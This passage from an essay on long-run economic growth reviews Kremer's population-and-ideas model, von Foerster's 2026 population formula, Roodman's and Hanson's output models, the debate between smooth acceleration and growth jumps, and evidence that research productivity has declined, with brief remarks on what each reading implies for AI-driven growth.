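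Growth can accelerate even as new ideas become harder to find. With λ at 1 and land's share at one third, acceleration stops only if φ is −2 or lower, and whether φ is that low is an open question. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found that estimating a key parameter of the model from more recent data may remove the hyperbolic growth.

### A million years of population figures

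Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population since one million BC. The growth rates below are yearly averages calculated from those estimates, except for 25,000–10,000 BC, where Kremer used a separate series to avoid mixing two sets of estimates.

| Period | Population at start (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000–300,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 300,000–25,000 BC | 1 | 0.0004% |
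| 25,000–10,000 BC | 3.3 | 0.003% |
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 | 0.004% |
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 | 0.06% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 | 0.12% |
| 1–1000 | 170 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 425 | 0.18% |
| 1700–1800 | 610 | 0.39% |
| 1800–1900 | 900 | 0.59% |
| 1900–1950 | 1,625 | 0.87% |
| 1950–1970 | 2,516 | 1.92% |
| 1970–1990 | 3,693 | 1.84% |

The rise in population growth rates is clear over long periods, and it began well before the industrial revolution. By Kremer's calculation, growth averaged less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. But the increase was uneven, and in the first millennium AD population grew only about a third as fast as in the millennium before. From 100 million people in 500 BC, the population doubled five times, in roughly 1,100, 870, 300, 125 and 65 years. Each of the last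 three intervals was about half as long as the one before or shorter, as the model predicts, but the second was only about a fifth shorter than the first.

Kremer then regressed the population growth rate in each of 37 periods on the population at the start of the period. The coefficient was 0.52, with a standard error of 0.03, so each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point of faster annual growth. If invention did not depend on population, the coefficient should have been zero. The intercept was close to zero, which also fits the model, because a growth rate proportional to population should be near zero when there are almost no people. For 1700, when there were 610 million people, the regression predicts a growth rate of 0.32%, and the actual rate over the next fifty years was 0.33%.

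The coefficient stayed between 0.50 and 0.55 when Kremer dropped the data from before 200 BC or gave longer periods more weight. It rose to 1.11 when he used only evenly spaced periods, nearly all of them 200 years long. He had expected an increase, because in the model the growth rate rises during a period, while the regression uses only the population at the start of the period.

Population estimates by other scholars gave similar results, with coefficients of 0.50 for Colin Clark's figures, 0.52 for Edward Deevey's and 0.82 for John Durand's. These checks are weaker than they look, because Durand's series has only five periods and Deevey's figures also supply the earliest part of the main series. Kremer also found positive coefficients for Europe, China and India separately, but these regions exchanged technology, so they were not independent cases.

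A more flexible regression let the growth rate depend on population raised to some power, and estimated that power at 1.03, close to the 1 that the simple model predicts. Other versions gave estimates between 0.91 and 1.43. Kremer advises taking all these estimates "with a grain of salt", because a wide range of values fits the data nearly as well. Any positive power makes growth faster than exponential, so the exact value matters less than whether it is above zero.

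The estimated power doesn't determine λ and φ separately, because different combinations of the two produce the same population history. Kremer separated them by assuming modern growth rates of 2% a year for TFP and 1% for population, which gave a φ of 0.4 and a λ of 1.2. A λ above 1 means that each person invents more when the population is larger, perhaps because people can specialize and exchange ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a λ of 0.75, which implies that each person invents less when the population is larger.

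The same population history could also arise without population affecting technology, if φ were about 4. Technology would then accelerate by itself, and population would follow. Kremer rejects this explanation because each doubling of technology would raise its growth rate eightfold. Kremer estimated that technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War, but growth had not risen nearly that much.

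### Wars, plagues and new land

Several disasters interrupt the pattern. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people, and China's population fell from 115 million to 86 million during the century of the Mongol conquests. Between 1600 and 1650, the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty kept world population from growing. When Kremer ran the regression on successively longer stretches of history without weighting periods by their length, the link between population and growth lost statistical significance after the Roman decline, after the Black Death and again in 1600–1650.

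In reply, Kremer points out that the unweighted regression gives a fifty-year disaster as much influence as a period lasting thousands of years. When periods are weighted by length, the link is significant for every stretch that ends after 4000 BC. This defence is reasonable because the model describes a long-run tendency and allows for random shocks. But the model is less useful over a few centuries, when a war or an epidemic can matter more than the number of inventors.

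The early farming era fits the model worse. Between 5000 and 1000 BC, population grew from 5 million to 50 million, or by about 0.06% a year, more than twice the rate the regression implies even for 50 million people. Kremer found some evidence of a break around 200 BC, and suggests that people may have been settling new land, which the model leaves out. If so, population is also an imperfect gauge of technology. This agrees with Garfinkel's view, based on a brief reading of the history of agriculture, that the model probably overstates the role of innovation in early growth. A more basic worry is that Garfinkel traces the population figures for 10,000–400 BC to a single speculative paragraph.

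The earliest figures raise a different problem, because the inventors of one million years ago were *Homo erectus*, with a brain of about 900 cubic centimetres, compared with 1,350 today. Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, describes a version of the model in which inventiveness itself evolves, because a larger population produces more useful mutations. In this version, evolution accounts for part of the acceleration at first but almost none of it by the time population explodes, so the growth of recent millennia still comes mainly from the number of people.

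### Regions cut off by rising seas

Regions that were cut off from each other provide something close to an experiment on what would have happened with fewer people, which world totals can't show. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea level and flooded the land bridges between continents. For more than 11,000 years there was almost no contact between the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If the regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people, and the model predicts that they would pull ahead.

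| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 |

The regions' technology in 1500 followed the same order as their size. The Old World was the most advanced. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost some earlier skills. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size had made no difference, the four regions that still had inhabitants would have had a 1 in 24 chance of ending up in this order. Including Flinders Island,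 Kremer puts the chance at 1 in 120.

Tasmania's population density was about the same as Australia's, which fits the model less well. Kremer notes that more than half of Australia is desert, so Tasmania probably had fewer people for its amount of usable land. The model also predicts that, because growth accelerates, size should matter little among small regions and a lot among big ones. The evidence roughly matches this prediction. Australia has over 100 times Tasmania's area but had a similar density, while the Old World has eleven times Australia's area and had more than 150 times its density.

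Kremer also used the model to calculate each region's population density in 1500. He started every region at 0.031 people per square kilometre and set inventiveness so that the Old World would reach its actual density. The model gave 0.031 for Tasmania and 0.034 for Australia, both close to historical estimates. For the Americas it gave 0.056, less than a sixth of the estimate. With a larger starting population and sub-Saharan Africa treated as a separate region, the figure for the Americas rises to about 0.2.

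This calculation is fragile. The formula makes the Old World's population infinite so soon after 1500 that raising inventiveness by less than 1% would move that point before 1500. The calculation also requires more than six times the inventiveness that the regression on world population suggests, though different assumptions about the starting population and contact between regions close much of the gap. The order of the regions is better evidence than the calculated densities.

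Even the order rests on very few cases. A probability of 1 in 24 is about 4%, just below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and one exception would have pushed it above that threshold. Kremer adds Britain and Japan, which also fell behind after losing their land connections and then caught up when immigrants brought new technology from the mainland. But Britain and Japan were never as isolated as the other regions.

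The regions differed in more than size. In the geographer Jared Diamond's account, which Ashraf and Galor rely on, farming began where people could find suitable wild plants and animals to domesticate. The Old World may therefore have led because it had more suitable species, not because it had more inventors. Tasmania is harder to explain this way, since it lacked tools that neighbouring hunter-gatherers had. Diamond too attributes its simple technology to its small population. The comparison is good evidence that small, isolated groups fall behind, but much weaker evidence that the rate of invention is proportional to population.

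### Other reasons for faster invention

Besides population growth, better rewards for inventors can speed up invention. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999), Charles Jones built a model with the same feedback between people and ideas, but added a variable for the share of output that goes to inventors. In a simulation, the number of new ideas per year rose about 110,000-fold between 25,000 BC and the twentieth century. Population accounted for a factor of 108, help from earlier discoveries for a factor of 4, and better rewards for inventors, through property rights and similar institutions, for a factor of 245. Jones chose the changes in the inventors' share to make the model match the population record, so the factor of 245 may include influences that the model leaves out. Still, the simulation suggests that population growth may explain less than half of the acceleration.

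The economist Ester Boserup argued in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965) that farming communities are unlikely to change their methods unless a growing population forces them to. As Curry and Koczberski summarize the theory, people with too little land adopt more intensive methods, which produce more food from the same area but require more labour for each unit of food. Farmers have little reason to accept the extra work until they need the food. In this theory, population growth leads to new technology by creating a need for it.

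Boserup also doubted that better technology always led to more people. In *Population and Technology in Preindustrial Europe*, she pointed out that more food would not raise the population where something other than food limited it.

In the 1980s, the economist Ronald Lee combined Malthus's theory that better technology raises population with Boserup's theory that population pressure improves technology. His model produces accelerating growth, as does Kremer's, which follows it closely. It is therefore hard to tell from the world population record whether people invented more because there were more of them or because they were short of land.

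Kremer objects that if need drives invention, people should have invented less as they became richer, but income and invention rose together. The objection is strongest for the past two centuries, since incomes rose little before then and Boserup was writing about traditional farming. The separated regions are a better test. If they all started with the same population density, as Kremer assumes, their people were about equally short of land. The larger regions' lead would then be explained by their greater number of inventors rather than by population pressure alone.

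Premise 2 requires that a shortage of minds held back progress. That is true if the number of inventors determined the pace of progress, even though brains themselves hardly changed. If need determined the pace, communities could have adopted better methods sooner but had no reason to, and more minds would have made little difference.

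## One long acceleration or a few separate jumps?

World population and output have grown far faster in recent centuries than in ancient times. The growth rate may have risen continuously, as in Kremer's model, or it may have stayed roughly steady for thousands of years at a time and jumped when people took up farming and, much later, industry. Acceleration is normal for the economy if the rise was continuous, but rare if it came in jumps. In that second case, two or three past jumps are a poor guide to the next.

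### The formula that gave infinity in 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who in 1960 forecast an infinite world population for 13 November 2026, worked from 24 population estimates for dates between the time of Christ and 1958. They assumed that population grows faster the larger it is, because people who can communicate can cooperate against natural hazards. They then chose the constants that brought their equation closest to the estimates:

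population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The denominator is roughly the number of years left, so each doubling takes about half the remaining time. The formula's typical error was about 7%, which is small for a single equation covering two thousand years. The date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

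The table compares the formula's results with actual mid-year populations. The actual figures up to 1995 come from De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), the 2024 figure from the United Nations (2024), and the 2026 figure from the UN projections in Statistics Times' *World population*.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
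| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 1995 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 2024 | 76 | 8.2 |
| 2026 | about 480 | 8.3 |

Population stayed close to the formula for more than thirty years, but the growth rate diverged much earlier. According to Our World in Data, population growth peaked at 2.3% a year in 1963, when the formula implied only 1.6%. By the early 1980s, the formula implied 2.2%, but actual growth had fallen to about 1.7%. The total stayed close to the formula for another decade only because growth in the 1960s had been faster than predicted. A forecast of accelerating growth can therefore look accurate for years after the acceleration has stopped.

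Cohen argues that von Foerster's forecast failed because it did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The 1960 paper discussed smaller families, but as something society would have to bring about through a control mechanism called a "peoplo-stat". The engineers calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate by about half, which they expected to be extremely difficult. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the global birth rate is now roughly half its 1960 level. The United Nations expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

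### Roodman's model of world output

In 2020 David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, applied a similar equation to world output. Roodman considered output a better indicator of the capacity to innovate, and its growth had slowed less than that of population. The data start in 10,000 BC, with 4 million people living on about $400 a year each in 1990 prices, and end in 2019. The core of the model is

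growth rate of output = s × output^B

where s sets the overall speed and B is the growth exponent m minus 1, applied to output instead of technology. Growth therefore accelerates whenever B is above 0. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55, which means that a doubling of output raises its growth rate by 46%. In Kremer's simplest model, a doubling of population raises its growth rate by 100%.

Roodman's main addition was to let chance affect the path of output. A plague or a lucky invention changes output, and because growth depends on output, the effect carries over into later centuries. Roodman chose the constants that made the actual record most probable and then simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one of the first twenty, output exploded before 3000 BC, while in some others it still hadn't by AD 5000. In the simulations that started from 10,000 BC, the median date at which output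 became infinite was 1527. In those that started from actual output in 2019, it was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

Roodman also tested whether the industrial revolution could have been an ordinary fluctuation around the curve. Fitted only to the data up to 1700, the model put actual output in 1820 at the 95th percentile of its simulations. Roodman then added each new figure to the data in turn, but output in 1870 and 1913 still came out above the 90th percentile. Three such results in a row are unlikely if the model is right, and Roodman concluded that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. On the smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047, output would have grown to about two and a half times its 2000 level by 2019, but it only doubled.

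The model has some basis in standard economics. Roodman took the neoclassical growth model, which assumes technological progress, and let the economy invest in technology as it does in machines and skills. In his example, labour, capital, skills and technology all start at 1 unit, and so does yearly output. In the first generation, investment adds 1 unit to each. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times the output, the next generation adds 4 units to each input. That triples every input and raises output to 36, a ninefold increase after the first generation's fourfold one.

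Even so, Roodman does not expect infinite output. He takes the infinity as a sign that the model omits something that becomes important once growth is very fast. For example, it omits the time innovations take to spread, which would keep output finite, though possibly enormous. It also omits natural resources. When Roodman added a stock of resources that production uses up, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. The model does not account for the possibility that people might change their behaviour before that happens. Roodman concludes that the economy is unstable over the long run and could spike or plunge. If the old pattern continues, he considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion.

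### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson had already described much the same record differently. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised 2000) models world output as the sum of several parts, each growing at its own constant rate. A fast-growing part can stay too small to notice for a long time, but eventually it dominates the total.

A jump between growth modes can look like a smooth acceleration while it is under way. Suppose an old economy of size 1,000 doubles every 900 years, and a new one of size 1 doubles every 15 years. Their combined output grows by about 0.08% a year at first, 0.2% after 75 years, 2.3% after 150 years and eventually 4.7%. Each economy grows at a constant rate throughout, but someone who saw only the total would see growth accelerate continuously for two or three centuries.

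Hanson fitted two models of growth, each combining exponential terms, to 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. He chose the sizes and growth rates of the terms to minimize the squared errors in the logarithm of output. One model adds four terms. The other, which he prefers, blends three terms using a formula that lets each transition between them be sudden or gradual.

| Mode | Doubling time (sum of four) | Begins to dominate | Doubling time (blend of three) | Begins to dominate |
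|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The unnamed mode has no obvious historical meaning and seems to be there only to make the industrial transition gradual enough. In the blended version, farming replaced hunting quickly, which makes sense because the two competed for land and labour. Industry took over from farming slowly, perhaps because the two helped each other. Better farming released workers for factories, and factories supplied farmers with better tools.

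The average error was 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the blend, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. But much of this advantage may come from flexibility, since four exponential terms have eight adjustable constants and a simple hyperbola has about three.

Some of the industrial mode's measured speed also comes from the choice of data. Hanson used De Long's preferred output series, which raises output per person by an additional factor of four between 1800 and the present to reflect the value of new kinds of goods. De Long describes this factor as "somewhat arbitrarily" chosen. World output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century with the adjustment and 19-fold without it.

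To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would differ from the industrial mode about as much as past modes had differed from their predecessors. Output would then double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in the blended version, and anywhere from every 18 days or so to every 4 years in the sum of four terms. The next mode's arrival date is even less certain, because it depends on what one assumes the modes share. If each mode multiplies output by a similar amount before the next arrives, the blended version gives 1976 or 1996, both already past when Hanson revised the paper. Counting the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode adds another estimate, 2072. If each mode instead lasts for a similar number of its own doublings, the estimates are 2067, 2075 and 2120.

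Hanson checked the method by using only data up to 1900. The blended version gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but put the transition around 2060 instead of 2020. It predicted that output would rise 22-fold by 2000, well short of the 37-fold rise in the data. The sum of four terms came much closer, predicting a 35-fold rise. Hanson concluded that the method estimates growth rates more reliably than dates. However, world output took 19 years to double after 2000, which does not support the 6.3-year figure.

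### How ancient population and output figures are made

Both models depend on figures for periods with few written records. Ancient China and Rome took censuses, but for most places and times historians have had to infer population from indirect evidence. The most widely used source is the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. They admitted that their early figures were hypothetical, but joked that they had not often "just pulled numbers out of the sky."

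The economic historian Timothy Guinnane was harsher in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years* (2023). He argued that many of the atlas's estimates are little more than guesses and that they do not reflect research since 1978. He also objected that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy. Where they did, using their figures to measure economic growth is circular.

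Other population series give similar totals, but this is weak confirmation. De Long remarks that the agreement does not mean that they are correct, "just that they are the same". The series he compared differ widely only around 5000 BC, where one estimate is about eight times the others.

Estimates of ancient output are derived mostly from population estimates. Between 1820 and the Second World War, each additional percentage point of annual world population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. De Long assumed that this relationship also held in earlier times, used it to estimate ancient incomes from population growth, and multiplied by population to get total output. The economic historian Angus Maddison preferred to assume that income grew slowly in some regions after 1500 and not at all in Asia and Africa until 1820. De Long also extended Maddison's approach to earlier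 periods by holding income at subsistence before 1500.

Using output or population data makes little difference to the long-run pattern, because nearly all output growth before 1800 came from population growth. For the same reason, Roodman's and Hanson's output data can't independently confirm what Kremer found in population data. Errors in the population figures would affect all three models.

### Did growth speed up between 5000 BC and 1500?

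Garfinkel's critique concerns the farming era. A single accelerating curve requires growth to have risen steadily during that era, while separate growth modes do not. Modern growth rates are so much higher than earlier ones that a curve can fit the whole record well even if it describes the farming era incorrectly. Garfinkel therefore fitted an equation like Roodman's to population data up to 1700 only. He estimated the exponent B at between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range compatible with plain exponential growth (B = 0). He added that the data were too poor for this result to be strong evidence.

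Simple averages are no clearer, because whether they show growth accelerating in the farming era depends on the dividing line and on a single uncertain estimate. On the population figures that Kremer and De Long used, growth averaged 0.07% a year from 5000 BC to AD 1 and 0.06% from then to 1500. If we divide the era at 1000 BC instead, growth rises from 0.06% to 0.09%. If the one much higher estimate for 5000 BC is right, growth before AD 1 was only about 0.03% a year, and it doubled afterwards.

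Any acceleration was also smaller than Roodman's exponent implies. In De Long's series, output grew by about 0.04% a year between 5000 and 4000 BC and by 0.10% a year between AD 1000 and 1500, when the economy was about 70 times larger. If the exponent, B, were 0.55, the growth rate should have risen about tenfold, but it rose only two and a half times. The later period includes the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, and Roodman's model allows for random shocks of that size. In *Ian Morris on whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, the historian describes the long record as a rising trend with very large swings around it. The trend is hard to measure because the record contains so few of these swings.

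Growth clearly sped up after 1500, but Garfinkel thinks even this may not reflect the long-run feedback between people and ideas. Potatoes and maize from the Americas allowed Europe, Asia and Africa to feed many more people, and that exchange of crops could happen only once. Garfinkel also collected studies that infer past populations from radiocarbon-dated remains. They suggest that intensive farming brought surges of growth to different regions at different times. If so, the smooth rise in the world total may be the sum of many regional jumps.

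Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth is proportional to the size of the economy, as in Kremer's model, where B equals 1. He argued that the important question is whether B is above 0, since any positive value means acceleration. He is right about the mathematics, and his point answers critics who reject only the value of 1. But it doesn't establish acceleration before 1700, since Garfinkel's range for that period includes 0. Roodman also objected that nobody had stated the jumps theory precisely enough to test it against the data as he had tested his own curve. Still, he found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, which his own results for the nineteenth century also suggest.

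The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the single curve by comparing longer periods. World output grew roughly fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the preceding 10,000 years, but in De Long's series it grew only about 50-fold. This is good evidence that growth accelerated over the whole span, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The earlier period begins before most people farmed, so a single jump from hunting to farming would also explain its slower growth. The result also depends on the data. As Christiano acknowledged, if output only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, which is not far from De Long's 50-fold.

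Christiano also doubted that the farming surges had a clear cause. Many regions already had some agriculture before growth rose, so archaeologists may have dated the start of "intensive" farming by the surge itself. Garfinkel agreed this was possible. His preferred alternative to a single noisy curve was less tidy than Hanson's. Growth within each era may have been irregular, with a rough ceiling that rose when farming and then industry arrived. He considered this at least about as plausible as the single curve.

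Holden Karnofsky has used the accelerating curve to argue that this century could be the most important in history. In the Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth*, he calls the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with that curve. He allows that perfect data might show continuous acceleration in some periods and distinct jumps in others. That seems a fair reading of the record as a whole, but the figures for the farming era alone are too weak to favour either account.

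### What each reading implies for AI

If growth followed a single curve, the likely cause was Kremer's feedback loop between people and ideas, which weakened once richer people began having fewer children. AI could restore the loop if a larger economy could build more machine researchers instead of raising more human ones. Growth would then accelerate again from its present rate. Roodman's date of 2047 would still mean little, because his calculation assumes the loop never weakened.

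If growth came in jumps, a long period of steady growth does not prove that the rate is fixed. Farming economies had grown at much the same slow pace for thousands of years before industry, and in Hanson's preferred version each new mode of growth was more than a hundred times faster than the last. But the past jumps do not show that AI will cause another. Karnofsky accepts that there is no strong reason to expect the timing or speed of new modes to follow a pattern, though he considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess. He thinks his own conclusions about AI would still hold if growth did come in jumps, but with somewhat weaker support.

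The two readings also differ on what would follow an acceleration. On a single curve, the growth rate keeps rising until something stops it, whereas after a jump the economy settles into exponential growth at a higher rate, which is compounding in the strict sense. After one of Philippon's breaks in productivity, the percentage rate would decline again. A series of jumps could still resemble a single curve. Roodman noted that if Hanson's next mode doubled output every few weeks, the one after it might arrive within days.

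A jump might also come with little warning. Hanson illustrated this with a new mode that doubles output every 2.3 weeks and first becomes noticeable in 2041. It raises the economy's growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040, then by 6% in 2041, for example from 4% to 4.24%. If nothing slows this growth, by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

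## Why growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century

Growth in the richest economies has stopped accelerating, whether it had sped up smoothly or in jumps. The economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that American income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years. (Callum Jones, who co-wrote *Is Growth Additive?*, is a different economist.) The average over two centuries is lower, about 1.5% according to Boppart and Klenow's textbook slides, *Chapter 13* (2026), because growth was slower before it settled.

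The 2% is a long-run average with large swings around it. Boppart and Klenow calculate that output per worker grew by 3.3% a year in 1948–1973, 1.5% in 1973–1995, 2.8% in 1995–2007 and 1.6% in 2007–2020. Most of the variation came from TFP. Growth showed no upward trend, even though research expanded greatly. According to Jones (2002), the share of American workers doing research and development (R&D) tripled between 1950 and 1993, from about 0.25% to more than 0.75%. In Kremer's model more inventors mean faster growth, so growth should have risen several-fold.

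### Richer people had fewer children

Kremer's feedback loop works only while better technology leads to more people. Over the past two centuries that link reversed, and women in richer countries had fewer children. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to stay constant. In 2015–2020, according to the United Nations figures in Jones (2022), *The End of Economic Growth?*, the average was 1.7 in high-income countries and in China, 1.8 in the United States, and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. India averaged 2.2. The world average was 2.5, about half its level in the early 1950s. In many economic models, the decline reflects a trade-off, with parents having fewer children and investing more in each child's education.

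This change was enough to end the acceleration, even if people remained just as inventive. In the Malthusian example with fixed additions to technology, the growth exponent drops from 3 to 0 once population stops responding to technology and stays constant, so growth becomes linear. Premise 2 is therefore only partly right about the modern period. The supply of minds may well have limited growth, but family choices, as well as biology, held that supply down.

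The dates fit this explanation only loosely. American income growth had settled near 2% by the late nineteenth century, while world population growth kept rising until 1963. One likely reason is that a few rich countries did most of the research, so the number of people working at the technological frontier did not follow world population.

### What steady growth requires

Paul Romer's 1990 model of research-driven growth, which later earned him a Nobel Prize, sets both λ and φ in the idea production function to 1. A constant number of researchers then produces constant percentage growth, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that the history of the industrial countries contradicts the second prediction, and set φ below 1 to make the model fit that history. Economists call the modified model semi-endogenous because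 growth comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

The solution takes a few lines. Dividing the idea production function by A gives

growth rate of technology = δ × L^λ / A^(1−φ)

The top of the fraction is research effort, allowing for duplication. The bottom shows how much harder a given percentage improvement becomes as technology advances. The growth rate stays constant only if the top and the bottom grow equally fast. If research labour grows at a rate n, the top grows at λn. If technology grows at a rate g, the bottom grows at (1 − φ)g. Setting the two equal gives

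g = λn / (1 − φ)

The ratio λ / (1 − φ) is called the returns to research, r, so technology grows at the rate r × n in the long run.

For example, if λ is 1 and φ is −2, r is one third. If the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, technology then grows by 1% a year. After about 70 years, technology has doubled and there are eight times as many researchers. But each 1% improvement now takes eight times as much research (2^3), so the growth rate is still 1%.

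Exponential growth in technology thus depends on exponential growth in research labour. Jones (2022) argues in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that this growth in labour naturally comes from population, because people reproduce in proportion to their numbers. Better education can make each researcher more productive, but the effect levels off because nobody can study for more than a lifetime.

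The table continues the example. Technology starts at 1, growing by 1% a year, and research labour then grows at one of four rates.

| Growth of research labour | Technology after 70 years | Technology after 200 years | Growth rate after 200 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 2.0 | 7.4 | 1% | grows 1% a year |
| 1% a year | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.37% | grows 0.33% a year |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.14% | growth rate falls towards zero |
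| −1% a year | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.04% | stops at 1.59 |

When n falls to zero, technology keeps improving without limit, but more and more slowly. Its next doubling takes 233 years instead of 70. In this example the absolute gain each year also shrinks, so growth is slower than linear. It would be linear if φ were exactly 0.

How quickly growth slows to its long-run rate depends on φ, which measures how much past discoveries help or hinder new research. Jones considers an economy growing at 2% a year with a long-run rate of 1%. Growth takes 14 years to fall halfway to the long-run rate if φ is −2, and about 200 years if φ is 0.8. An economy can therefore grow faster than its long-run rate for generations if past discoveries help researchers enough.

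### How much harder improvement has become

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested Romer's assumption that a constant amount of research produces constant percentage growth. It defined research productivity as the percentage growth rate divided by the "effective number of researchers". The OECD explains this measure as R&D spending divided by scientists' wages, which gives the number of scientists the budget could hire if it paid for nothing else.

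Across the American economy, the effective number of researchers has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has been flat or falling. Bloom and colleagues concluded that research productivity halves every 13 years, so the United States must double its research effort that often to keep the same growth rate. Economists have proposed the longer training researchers now need as one cause. Jones converts the figures into a φ of about −2 if λ is 1, or about −1 if researchers partly duplicate each other's work and λ is ¾. In both cases, r is near one third or a little above.

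Bloom and colleagues then looked at separate technologies, in case the national figures were misleading. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This growth rate of 35% a year held from the early 1970s into the 2010s. To sustain it, Intel, Samsung and other chip companies increased their research effort 18-fold, or roughly 7% a year. At λ = 1, 7% growth in effort and 35% growth in chip density imply a φ of about 0.8.

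Chips improved exponentially for four decades, but each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip needed about 14% more research effort than the one before. If companies had kept research at its 1971 level, progress would have slowed, though the number of transistors would still have grown faster than linearly. A steady exponential trend in a technology is therefore not evidence that its improvement sustains itself.

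The decline was much steeper for crops. Jones reports estimates for corn and soybeans that correspond to a φ of about −5 or −6. The next table uses the estimates to show how much research effort must increase to keep the percentage growth rate constant when the technology doubles, assuming λ = 1.

| Technology | φ | Research effort needed after one doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density (Moore's law) | 0.8 | 1.15 times as much |
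| Whole US economy | −2 | 8 times as much |
| Corn and soybeans | −5 to −6 | 64 to 128 times as much |

For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured research output by counting the years of life saved by falling death rates from particular diseases. Research productivity declined for heart disease and several kinds of cancer, by factors of 1.2 to 25.3. They also found declines among publicly traded firms. The results are impressively consistent across such different fields, though critics have argued that some of the consistency comes from the method.

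### Are ideas harder to find, or only growth?

The main objection to the finding that research productivity fell is about how ideas are counted. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues define an idea about chips as something that raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014 instead of falling 18-fold. The yearly increase in transistors per chip was about 1.16 million times larger in 2014 than in 1971, with only 18 times the research effort.

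Bloom and colleagues also use different units for different cases. In medicine they count added years of life, because life expectancy has risen roughly linearly. For crops they use percentages, although yields have also risen roughly linearly. If they had used percentages for medicine, research productivity would have fallen by a factor of 1.9 overall. On a scale that treats each further year of life as harder to add, it would have risen by a factor of 1.2. Guzey and colleagues object that if researchers choose the unit so that progress looks constant, research productivity must fall whenever spending rises.

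The objection is right about the word "ideas". Bloom and colleagues wrote that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. Their evidence is stronger on that narrower question, and the two results for chips don't conflict. With φ at 0.8, past progress makes it easier to add a transistor (φ is above 0) but harder to achieve the percentage increases that compounding requires (φ is below 1). For the economy as a whole, a φ of −2 means that even adding the same absolute amount to productivity has become harder.

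Guzey and colleagues also doubt the case studies because progress within one field may become harder while researchers open up new fields, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Only economy-wide figures can test this, and these depend on TFP, which they consider a terrible measure of innovation.

Linear growth in TFP would explain why percentage growth slowed, but not why research effort rose. On Philippon's figures, TFP at the frontier rose about 4.8-fold between 1930 and 2020, by the same amount each year. Research effort rose more than twentyfold, so with λ at 1 the yearly gain stays constant only if φ is again about −2 (4.8² is about 23). On this reading, TFP grew linearly because rising research effort offset rising difficulty, and the yearly gains would shrink if research labour stopped growing.

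Jones and colleagues, whose own value for φ is close to zero, call estimates of φ from R&D data "rather unstable". They note that formal R&D is only a fraction of innovative activity and that records from before the Second World War are usually missing. Their value could be right if true research effort has grown far less than recorded R&D.

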